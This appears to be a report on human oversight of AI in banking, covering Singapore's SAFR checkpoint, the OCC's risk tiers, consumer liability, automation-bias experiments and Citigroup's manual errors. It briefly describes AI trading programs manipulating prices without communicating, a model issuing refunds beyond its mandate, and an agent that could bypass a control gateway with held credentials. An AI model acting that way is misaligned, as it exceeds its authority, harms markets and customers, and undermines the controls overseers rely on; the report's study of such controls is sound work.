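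A firm's own off switch can't do this, because the firm sees only its own orders. Having a person approve each trade might not help either. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School study in which simulated trading programs came to manipulate prices without communicating, by reacting repeatedly to one another. A person reviewing those trades one at a time might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

### Singapore's checkpoint for agents

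The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), with banks and technology firms, has proposed a way to control agents that act faster than people can follow. Their framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), came out on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means while the agent is working. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes SAFR as a checkpoint on every decision an agent makes, before the agent carries it out.

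The checkpoint has four parts, according to Fintech News Singapore. One identifies the agent, and another stores the rules that apply to it. A "disposition engine" then determines what happens to each proposed action, and a tamper-evident log records the decision. The checkpoint is meant to keep agents within mandates, policies and risk limits that the financial institution has set in advance, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*.

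Suppose a company's bank lets an agent pay the company's suppliers. The four possible outcomes might look like this:

| Proposed payment | Outcome | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| €8,000 to a regular supplier | The agent pays | None on this payment |
| €8,000 to the same supplier, a week earlier than usual | The agent pays, and the system flags the payment | Staff may look at it afterwards |
| €80,000 to a supplier's new bank account | The system escalates the payment | An employee approves or refuses it |
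| Any payment to a supplier on the bank's blocked list | The system rejects it | None, unless someone objects |

SAFR therefore combines several degrees of human intervention in one system, and staff workload depends on its thresholds. If an agent proposes 10,000 payments a day and the system escalates 2% of them, employees who spend five minutes on each need about 17 hours a day. At 10% they need about 83 hours, and the bank would probably be tempted to raise the threshold or hurry the reviews.

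A bank can build the checkpoint into a new agent or place a gateway between an existing agent and the systems it uses. The gateway works only if the agent has no other route to those systems. An agent that also held the password to the bank's payment system could bypass the gateway.

Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that firms have applied SAFR to routine payments within set mandates, document reviews in wealth management, and draft material for clients. But SAFR isn't regulatory guidance, and MAS doesn't require banks to use it.

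### What a customer consents to, and who pays for mistakes

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report requested by the FCA's board, describes five roles that people move through as AI becomes more autonomous. An operator uses AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. A consultant gives guidance while AI compares options and makes recommendations. An approver authorises actions that AI has prepared, and an observer monitors AI that acts continuously within agreed limits.

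In this report, the approver is a human in the loop, and the observer is a human on the loop only if they actually watch. A customer who signs a year-long grocery mandate and never looks at her statements has the observer's role but is not a human on the loop.

Mills expects consent to become more continuous and conditional, as customers set boundaries in advance instead of approving each step. That makes it harder to tell what someone agreed to. The customer in the hotel example consented to a price and a length of stay, but the mandate didn't include her wish for a quiet room.

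The Mills review found that around 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realise that formal routes to redress won't apply. The review recommends that the FCA help build the foundations for agentic finance but leaves the decisions to the FCA.

In the US, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their bank accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone else initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if a consumer gives another person her card or login and that person spends more than she allowed, she is generally liable until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

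The rule was designed for people such as relatives and colleagues, and it is unclear how well it fits an AI agent. Software isn't a "person" under Regulation E, but the company that runs it is. Three kinds of mistakes could lead to different results:

- **The agent buys the wrong item within her limits.** She gave it authority to spend the money, so she probably can't call the payment unauthorised. She would have to return the item or complain to the agent's provider.
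- **The agent spends more than the mandate allows.** She could argue that it had no authority for the payment. If she had given the agent her bank login, though, the bank could argue that the exception applies and she has to pay.
- **A criminal takes control of the agent.** This is closer to ordinary fraud, but the payment may carry a genuine mandate and a valid signature, which makes it harder for her to prove.

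A signed mandate helps with the second kind because it proves what the limit was. Google's protocol lets a card network compare the mandate with the disputed payment, but leaves the network to decide who bears the loss. Under Regulation E, a US customer who stops trusting an agent that has her login should both delete the app and tell her bank.

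## How bank supervisors grade AI uses by risk

Singapore's checkpoint sorts an agent's actions one at a time, but supervisors can also grade a whole use of AI, such as paying suppliers or summarising loan documents, and look for tighter controls where a failure would do more harm. In the US, the OCC took this approach on 4 November 2026 in a framework with four risk tiers. No other federal bank regulator had published a supervisory framework specifically for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

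### A guide for examiners

The OCC calls AI "super intelligence", a term it took from an executive order published in October 2026. OCC (2026) defines it as the technologies that US law already called artificial intelligence, plus their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term is therefore not limited to systems that outperform people, and it includes a tool that tidies up meeting notes. The OCC prepared the framework with AI's help and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content.

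The framework is for examiners, the OCC staff who inspect banks. It covers national banks, federal savings associations, and federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Its 16 components, which range from privacy to internal audit, fall under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Human review comes under both control and oversight, because a reviewer can stop a bad action and the bank needs someone to answer for the system.

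The framework creates no new duties. As Mayer Brown points out, the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC doesn't expect banks to grade themselves with the framework, and tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI agent pays the wrong supplier, that is an operational failure, just as if a clerk had done it.

### The four tiers

Crowell & Moring reproduce the tiers, which the table below paraphrases.

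| Tier | Typical profile | The OCC's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly by itself, with a high impact on customers or finances and little or no way to reverse it | Autonomous payment agents, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds, market access |
| 2: High | Acts directly or carries a lot of weight in a decision, with a human on the loop and a moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that agents send to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts, code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
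| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions, with a mandatory human in the loop, limited sensitive data and reversible results | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos, research with an agent's help |
| 4: Low | Has no access to customer or financial data, takes no direct action and stays under full human control | Internal productivity tools, general code assistance, answers to employees' questions |

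A fraud hold is a temporary block on a suspicious payment or account. The OCC puts releasing a hold in Tier 1 because a thief can take the money within seconds if AI wrongly releases it, whereas wrongly keeping a hold makes a genuine customer wait.

Some examples don't fit their tier's profile exactly. The Tier 2 profile describes a human on the loop, but in AI-assisted underwriting an employee may decide each loan, which is a human in the loop. The agent that FIS built for money-laundering alerts doesn't match the profile either, because an analyst has to confirm every outcome before a case closes. The OCC presumably puts these uses in Tier 2 because the AI's recommendation strongly influences the decision. Examiners have to judge each case because the OCC sets no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework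 for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

### Why a simple payment bot can rank above an advanced model

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors behind the tiers. Four concern the harm an error could do: the consequence of the decision, how reversible it is, its impact on customers or finances, and the sensitivity of the data. The other three are autonomy, explainability (whether the bank can trace an output to a reason, such as the one it must give a refused loan applicant), and provenance (where the system came from, such as an outside supplier).

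The list doesn't include technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

A simple program can pose more risk than an advanced language model. Suppose a program makes 1,000 payments a day to a bank's suppliers, averaging $5,000 each, and sends one in 1,000 to the wrong place. It would misdirect about $5,000 a day. Suppose also that a language model drafts 100 internal memos a day and makes a mistake in one out of 20. The model's error rate is 50 times as high, but staff can correct a memo before anyone relies on it, while the bank has to recover a wrong payment from whoever received it. A single faulty rule could also make the program pay every invoice twice, which would send out an extra $5 million in a day.

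A system's tier can change while its model stays the same. Suppose a bank has a language model that answers questions about card fees. If it drafts replies for staff to approve, it might belong in Tier 3. If it sends the replies itself, it fits the Tier 2 example of agents that message customers. If the bank then lets it refund fees and move money between accounts, it starts to look like a Tier 1 payment agent. Each change might take a developer only a few minutes, so if a bank grades a system only once, at purchase, the tier could soon be wrong.

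The OCC's remedy is a written purpose for each system, stating what it may do and when a person has to step in. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC suggests wording these limits so that the bank can test them. "Helps customers with fees" is too vague, but "may quote fees from the current list and may not issue refunds" would work. If the model refunds a $30 fee anyway, examiners may treat this as a control failure even if the bank owed the customer the money. This is sensible because the model can exceed its authority, and the next refund may be wrong.

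The two entries for coding tools follow the same logic. A chatbot that explains an error message to an engineer is in Tier 4, while an assistant that changes the bank's internal code, or changes who can see customer data, is in Tier 2, even if the same company sells both under one name.

### What makes a review real

A reviewer needs the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action, according to National Law Review's summary. Suppose an AI agent proposes to pay $80,000 into a supplier's new bank account. The reviewer needs to see the old account details and the message that asked for the change. She also needs to know that criminals often pose as suppliers, and to be allowed to hold the payment even if a manager wants it to go out that day. She should then phone the supplier on a number the bank already had.

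The reviewer also needs enough time. If she has to approve 400 payments in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can do at most 96. The other 304 approvals would be what the OCC calls "a nominal click", unless the bank paid four more people to check them. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the OCC includes operating volume among the factors that may determine how closely people are involved.

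Volume is also a problem for people who monitor agents. Under the OCC's definition, they need the authority and practical ability to intervene. If an agent makes 50 payments a minute, and an employee takes four minutes to notice a fault and another minute to stop the agent, 250 payments will have gone out. If the bank had capped the agent at five payments a minute, only 25 would have gone out in that time.

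The OCC suggests such caps, along with narrow permissions, circuit breakers that stop an agent automatically, and kill switches that let staff stop it. Ordinary technical monitoring may not be enough, because an agent can run without technical faults while doing the wrong thing. In the example above, a dashboard that only tracks whether the system is online would show no problem.

The framework also covers how banks correct mistakes. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that a bank may identify everyone affected by a faulty system, assess the harm to each and have someone independent verify that the repair is complete. If a chatbot wrongly told 1,000 customers that they would pay no fee abroad, a bank that compensated only the 20 who complained would leave out the other 980.

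Banks may have to prove that people intervened. Crowell & Moring recommends keeping records of approvals and interventions, plus logs that staff can compare with what the system was allowed to do. Banks can use such records to spot a reviewer who approves everything within seconds, but they are less useful for judging one who takes five minutes and checks the wrong things.

### Fraud and credit scores come under separate guidance

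The framework is mainly for generative AI and agents. US banks have separate guidance on model risk for conventional predictive models. Model risk is the harm that can result when a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) revised this guidance on 17 April 2026.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the April guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates, such as a fraud score or a default probability. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". They also left out software that follows fixed rules without using such theories.

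An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objected that the guidance left bankers to work out the risks of AI agents themselves. The OCC's November framework partly fills that gap but, like the guidance, isn't binding.

| System at a US bank | April guidance | November framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model that scores card payments for fraud | Applies | Less relevant |
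| Fixed rule that declines cards reported stolen | Doesn't apply | Probably of little relevance, unless the rule is part of an agent |
| Language model that summarises documents for a credit memo | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Agent that reads payslips, requests a credit score and approves the loan | Applies to the score | Applies to the agent |

For conventional fraud and credit models, the April guidance concentrates on having people test the model, check that the reasoning behind it is sound and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model gave 10,000 borrowers a 2% risk of default, about 200 should default. If 400 do, the model is underestimating the risk, and someone needs to find out why. None of this requires an employee to review individual decisions, so a bank can follow the guidance closely and still approve every small purchase and small loan automatically.

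It isn't always clear which of the two documents applies. "Real-time credit decisions" are a Tier 1 example, but many lenders make them with conventional scores. The OCC describes the November framework as "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI, but an examiner could still apply the same reasoning to an older model. A lender would be unwise to assume that its automatic refusals are low-risk just because they come from an older model.

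Systems that combine both kinds of AI are harder to check. In the table's last example, the agent might misread a monthly income of $4,000 as a weekly one and pass the wrong figure to the credit model. The model would then work correctly but score the applicant on the wrong income. Testing the credit model alone wouldn't reveal the error, so the bank has to test the whole system.

The April guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and the agencies state that not following it won't lead to supervisory criticism. They withdrew the 2011 guidance it replaced, and the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for money-laundering controls. The law still requires banks to give reasons for loan refusals and report suspicious activity.

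### Supervisors in Europe and Singapore

In its autumn 2026 risk report, the European Banking Authority warned that AI could expose banks to more fraud, cyberattacks and model risk, and that AI's benefits would depend on good implementation, governance and human oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026). This condition applies to all AI, so it helps a bank less than the OCC's tiers do in deciding whether a payment agent needs closer oversight than a drafting tool.

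The ECB included banks' use of AI in its supervisory priorities for 2026 to 2028. In earlier workshops, it found that banks planned more human validation for riskier uses, which is similar to the OCC's principle.

The EU's AI Act, which sets binding risk categories, treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts AI that detects financial fraud, whereas the OCC puts both credit decisions and the release of fraud holds in its top tier. The OCC's grouping makes more sense from the customer's point of view, since a mistake in either can cost her a lot of money.

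In Singapore, MAS proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Financial institutions would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. Reliance is similar to the OCC's autonomy factor, because it depends partly on how much people are involved. But complexity would count in Singapore, so an advanced drafting model could get a somewhat higher rating there than in the US. One reason to count complexity is that staff may struggle to predict how a complex model will fail, a concern the OCC partly covers through explainability.

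Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, doubt that a human in the loop should be the main safeguard and suggested that overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The OCC's tiers are compatible with that view. A named executive can be accountable for a payment agent that no employee watches minute by minute, as long as the executive has good reason to believe the limits and shut-offs work.

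### Whether tiers that bind nobody can change anything

A fair criticism of the tiers is that a bank may ignore them. The OCC's strongest routine tool is a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank has to address. Since 2 November 2026, two days before the framework came out, examiners have been able to issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that the OCC and FDIC adopted these standards in August to focus examiners on such risks. Crowell & Moring conclude that departing from the framework isn't enough by itself for a finding.

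Suppose an examiner discovers that staff at a large bank approve each of an AI agent's payments in three seconds, but no money has gone missing. The examiner can raise the concern and ask questions, and could make a formal finding before any loss if the practice threatened the bank's finances seriously enough. But errors that cost a few thousand customers $10 each would barely affect the finances of a bank with billions in profit, so examiners would probably need to show that the bank had broken a law to make a formal finding.

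Even so, Jones Day expects that examiners may refer to the framework in upcoming examinations, so banks have reason to prepare for its published questions. State supervisors published their own AI framework in September 2026, Steptoe notes, so state-chartered banks may face similar questions. Guidance is also quicker to change than law. The OCC plans to update its framework regularly, while the EU has postponed its binding duties for credit scoring to December 2027.

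Existing law can still be a strong deterrent, as Bank of America's $1.2 billion fine over its 20-point cut-off shows. The cut-off was one of the most expensive failures of automated monitoring, but neither document concentrates on simple rules of this kind. A cut-off set by judgement may well fall outside the April guidance, and it has little to do with generative AI.

The other main objection is that the tiers describe how banks already use AI without showing that this is safe. Tier 3 requires a human in the loop, Tier 2 has a human on the loop, and Tier 1, the riskiest, is for systems that act partly or wholly by themselves. The most dangerous uses therefore get the least human review of each action. Banks do work this way, with machines authorising payments and people reading memos, but the OCC also advises that higher-consequence uses may warrant more direct human oversight.

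The two ideas are consistent if the tier measures the risk and the bank then decides which controls to add. A Tier 1 payment agent might get a spending cap, a kill switch and human approval for large payments. But human review also helps determine the tier. A bank could add an employee who approves every payment, argue that its agent now only supports decisions, and claim a lower tier with lighter controls. If the employee never rejects a payment, the risk hasn't changed. An examiner can guard against this by first asking what would happen if the reviewer approved everything, then giving credit for the review only if the bank can show that it stops errors.

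The tier table contains no error rates or losses, so it can't show whether a human on the loop is enough for money-laundering alerts, or whether mandatory review of credit memos catches many errors. The OCC's ranking is still reasonable, because an irreversible payment needs more protection than an internal summary. If banks recorded failures and near misses by tier, along with who or what caught them, the OCC could compare similar systems with different controls to learn how much protection is enough, and move any examples that turned out to be in the wrong tier.

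## What human review catches and what it costs

In experiments, mostly outside banking, people usually do better with AI's help than without it, but they miss many of its errors and overrule some of its correct answers.

### People and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together did a task. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, as a reviewer at a bank would.

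The researchers compared results using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. People and AI together scored 0.64 above people working alone, but 0.23 below the better of the people or the AI working alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be about six points above the people and two points below the better of the two.

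| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with an open-ended result | +0.19, not statistically significant |
| People outperformed the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI outperformed people | −0.54 |

Approving or refusing a loan is a decision task, and writing a client email is a creation task. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 of the 370 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. This difference seems to support the common practice of having staff work on AI drafts while machines make small decisions alone. But the results measure the quality of the finished work, not how many of the AI's errors people found.

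In two tasks from one study, people working with an AI were more accurate than the AI alone only on the task they were already better at. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they introduced four more errors per 100 reviews than they corrected. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

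Most of these experiments used older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. In the only 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some of the data may be wrong. Still, an almost entirely different set of studies produced the same pattern.

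Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This result is exploratory, but it fits the lending experiments, where people helped most when they had information the model lacked.

### Bankers and recruiters overseeing a biased AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. The study came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and involved 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. It had three stages:

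1. The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each received a loan worth about €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. They also added up numbers for five minutes, which served as the job.
2. The researchers used the results to train two types of AI. The "generic" AI considered gender and nationality, and the "fair" AI didn't.
3. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from one of the AIs or with none. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

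The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals still followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Professionals without AI had favoured women, a preference that disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI strongly favoured men, and those using it discriminated against women. It also led them to discriminate against Italians.

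The professionals also ignored a lot of good advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and on average they earned no more with it than without it. The researchers call this reluctance to rely on a machine's advice "algorithm aversion". Despite it, the biased AI's advice still shifted enough choices to produce discrimination.

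Participants had a few euros at stake, while a real underwriter has more time and more to lose. But in follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. This is a problem for the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on human oversight to protect people's rights. An underwriter who reads one application at a time can't easily see that a model treats women worse on average. A lender is more likely to find out by comparing refusal rates for men and women with similar finances across thousands of decisions.

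### Checking a language model's answers

People are often poor at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 participants reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either a right or a wrong answer. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with having no chatbot. Using it also made people more confident, even when they were wrong.

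Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes an experiment with 359 people in which those who consulted a chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. As reviewers, they would have caught about one error in five.

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another study, which used a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People answered 27% of the questions correctly when working alone, but only 9% with the AI. Paying them for correct answers raised accuracy with the AI to 16%.

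None of these participants had the job of checking the answers, and the researchers made the AI give wrong answers unusually often. Someone who uses a reliable chatbot every day may be sensible to trust it on a puzzle. The results are more worrying for a reviewer whose only job is to find the occasional wrong answer.

People who oversee agents can also be too confident. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and missed silent defects, or faults that cause no visible failure. They ran generic checks instead of tests designed to expose a particular fault. In the card-fee change described earlier, the equivalent mistake would be rerunning the tests in euros and never trying a purchase in Czech koruna.

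In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person oversaw a team of AI agents in three scientific experiments and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the team's specialist agents. The agents also checked one another, so they may have caught some of the rest. They often found faults in code and logs, while the person often noticed results that made no scientific sense.

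Doctors have had similar results. In a 2026 randomised trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors with AI diagnosed patients better than doctors with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the trial didn't show that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone.

### Automation bias and what reduces it

Automation bias leads to two types of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when an anti-money-laundering analyst closes a suspicious alert because the AI recommended it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the machine didn't flag, such as an account the AI left out of its summary.

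*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study that shows how strong the effect can be. Researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
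| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, while five of the nine that did relied on online workers who had little reason to be careful. Bank staff have more reason to check properly, so the puzzle experiments may exaggerate how much they would miss. But expertise alone doesn't prevent automation bias, since the radiologists were experts too.

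Several changes to how people review AI output seem to help:

- **Feedback and pay.** PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports on Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 participants. A 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rejection of wrong answers from 20% to 42%. The experiment combined the two, so it doesn't show which mattered more. A bank could give its reviewers feedback by planting known errors in their work and telling them which ones they missed.
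- **Deciding first.** *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. This takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task.
- **Making corrections easy.** In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. If a reviewer can approve a payment with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the bank is encouraging approval.
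- **Explanations that make checking easier.** Explanations can make people trust wrong answers more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. A link from a figure in a memo to the right page of the accounts would probably help more than a paragraph arguing that the figure is correct.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied AI systems that withhold some predictions, usually because confidence is low. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but people also missed more of the cases they were supposed to find.

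### Two Citigroup errors that got past approval

Approval steps can also fail when no AI is involved. The Financial Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (2025) reports that the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024. A check for sanctions violations had blocked four transactions totalling $280. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't.

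A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the mistake (Estrada, 2025, *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*). A third employee noticed it 90 minutes after the bank posted the transaction, which took several hours to reverse (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). No money left the bank. Citigroup said a payment of that size could not have gone through and that other controls would have stopped it.

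A second approver is most useful when their mistakes are independent of the first approver's. If two people each catch 80% of errors, only 4% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 20% get past when they miss the same errors, so the second check adds nothing. People are also unreliable at noticing things they don't expect. A rule that rejected any amount above $10 billion would have stopped the entry without anyone having to notice it.

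Citigroup's trading error on 2 May 2022 cost it much more. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the value into the quantity field. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The system showed the trader 711 warnings in a single pop-up, with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader overrode most of them without scrolling down, which the system allowed. A final confirmation showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

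| What happened to the $444 billion basket | Value |
|---|---|
| Automatic blocks that the trader couldn't override stopped part of it | $248 billion |
| The trading system blocked seven more orders | about $7 billion |
| The rest went to a program that would sell it gradually over the day | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended 242 of these orders | $163 billion |
| The program sold shares before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

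The trader cancelled the orders 14 minutes after placing them. By then a major European share index had briefly fallen by about 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and two UK regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million, according to the FCA.

The people monitoring the trades were slower to respond than the trader. The usual monitoring team was short-staffed because of scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error. That desk received 284 alerts and escalated none of them. A separate risk team saw only eight alerts because its system had filtered out the rest. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders and followed up four hours later.

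A pop-up with 711 warnings gives a reviewer far too much to read. The FCA criticised the pop-up's design, but considered the main failing to be the lack of an automatic limit on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. An AI agent that asks for approval of every minor step could also give its reviewer too much to read.

### When a review pays for itself

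A simple rule can show whether a review is worth its cost. Let:

- p be the chance that an output contains an error,
- d be the share of errors that reviewers catch,
- L be the loss from an error that gets through,
- c be the cost of a review,
- w be the cost of the delay it causes.

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, reviewers still miss some errors, so the expected loss is p × (1 − d) × L, and the business also pays c + w. The review therefore saves p × d × L and is worthwhile if

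p × d × L > c + w.

This ignores errors that reviewers introduce. The table applies the rule to two illustrative cases with no cost of delay.

| | Card payment | Credit memo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (p) | 0.05% | 10% |
| Share of errors caught (d) | 80% | 60% |
| Loss per error (L) | €80 | €5,000 |
| Expected saving per review | €0.03 | €300 |
| Cost of a review (c) | €2 | €30 |

Reviewing a million card payments would cost €2 million and save about €32,000. Reviewing 1,000 credit memos would cost €30,000 and save €300,000.

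The experiments suggest that a 60% catch rate may be too optimistic for the memo. If reviewers caught only 20% of errors, as in the chatbot experiment, each review would still save €100. It would stop paying for itself only if they caught less than 6%. Even a mediocre review of a credit memo is therefore worth its cost. Reviewing every card payment would cost more than it saved, even if reviewers caught every error.

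A bank can also review selectively. Rearranging the rule gives the lowest error risk at which a review pays:

p > (c + w) / (d × L).

For card payments, that is €2 / (0.8 × €80), or about 3%. The issuer should check only payments with a fraud risk above this cut-off, which is about 60 times the average. If holding a payment also cost €1 in annoyed customers and lost sales, the cut-off would rise to nearly 5%. For an €8,000 payment with no cost of delay, it would fall to about 0.03%, which is why many banks escalate large payments even when they look ordinary.

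In the earlier card example, 7% of the payments that the model flagged were fraudulent, so checking them all would be worthwhile. At the recent euro-area fraud rate, only about 2% would be fraudulent, and on average a check would cost more than it saved. The issuer would then have to limit its checks to the riskiest flagged payments.

Selective review works only if the system flags the right cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in a US food-assistance programme, assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that staff correct 80% of those, so together they fix 64% of detectable errors. Even better reviewers can't correct errors that the AI never flags, so a bank also has to sample the unflagged cases.

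The most accurate AI may not need the least review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases but only 29.6% of the other's. One likely explanation is that the second system was better at detecting when it might be wrong. At 10,000 cases a day, the difference would be 960 reviews a day.

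The rule leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If reviewers wrongly changed 2% of correct credit memos, at €5,000 per error, these errors would cost an average of €90 per memo reviewed. The review would still be worthwhile, but in the hotel experiment people made the results worse even before counting the cost of their time.

How many payments a bank checks also depends on whose losses it counts. Customers bear 38% of card fraud losses. An issuer that counted only its own share of an €80 loss, about €50, would start checking at a fraud risk of 5% instead of 3%, and so would check fewer payments than is best for society.

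Rare disasters can be hard to see in an average loss. Reviewing trades might pay for itself by stopping one disaster like Citigroup's, even if it looks wasteful on 10,000 ordinary trades. But an automatic limit can stop an absurdly large trade more cheaply and reliably than a person can, so reviewers are more useful for errors that are hard to define in a rule.

### Oversight can cost more than the AI

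McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI customer service agent at a bank. Another 20% to 25% goes on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge for their models.

At the midpoints of these ranges, halving the price of tokens would cut the variable cost by about 11%, while halving the cost of oversight would cut it by about 36%. So a bank that wants cheaper agents should first look at why so many cases need a person. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work to produce fewer exceptions and simpler reviews.

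The estimate covers only variable costs, so it leaves out the computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. It is also specific to customer service in banking. Oversight would probably be a smaller share of the cost of writing code, which uses many more tokens. McKinsey bases the figures on its own analysis and doesn't publish the underlying data. It also advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

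A bank can run up this cost without reviewing everything. When a bank uses agents to sign up new customers, McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10% to 20% of the agents' runs. If people reviewed the same share of the customer service agent's runs, each review would cost roughly 20 times as much as the tokens for one run.

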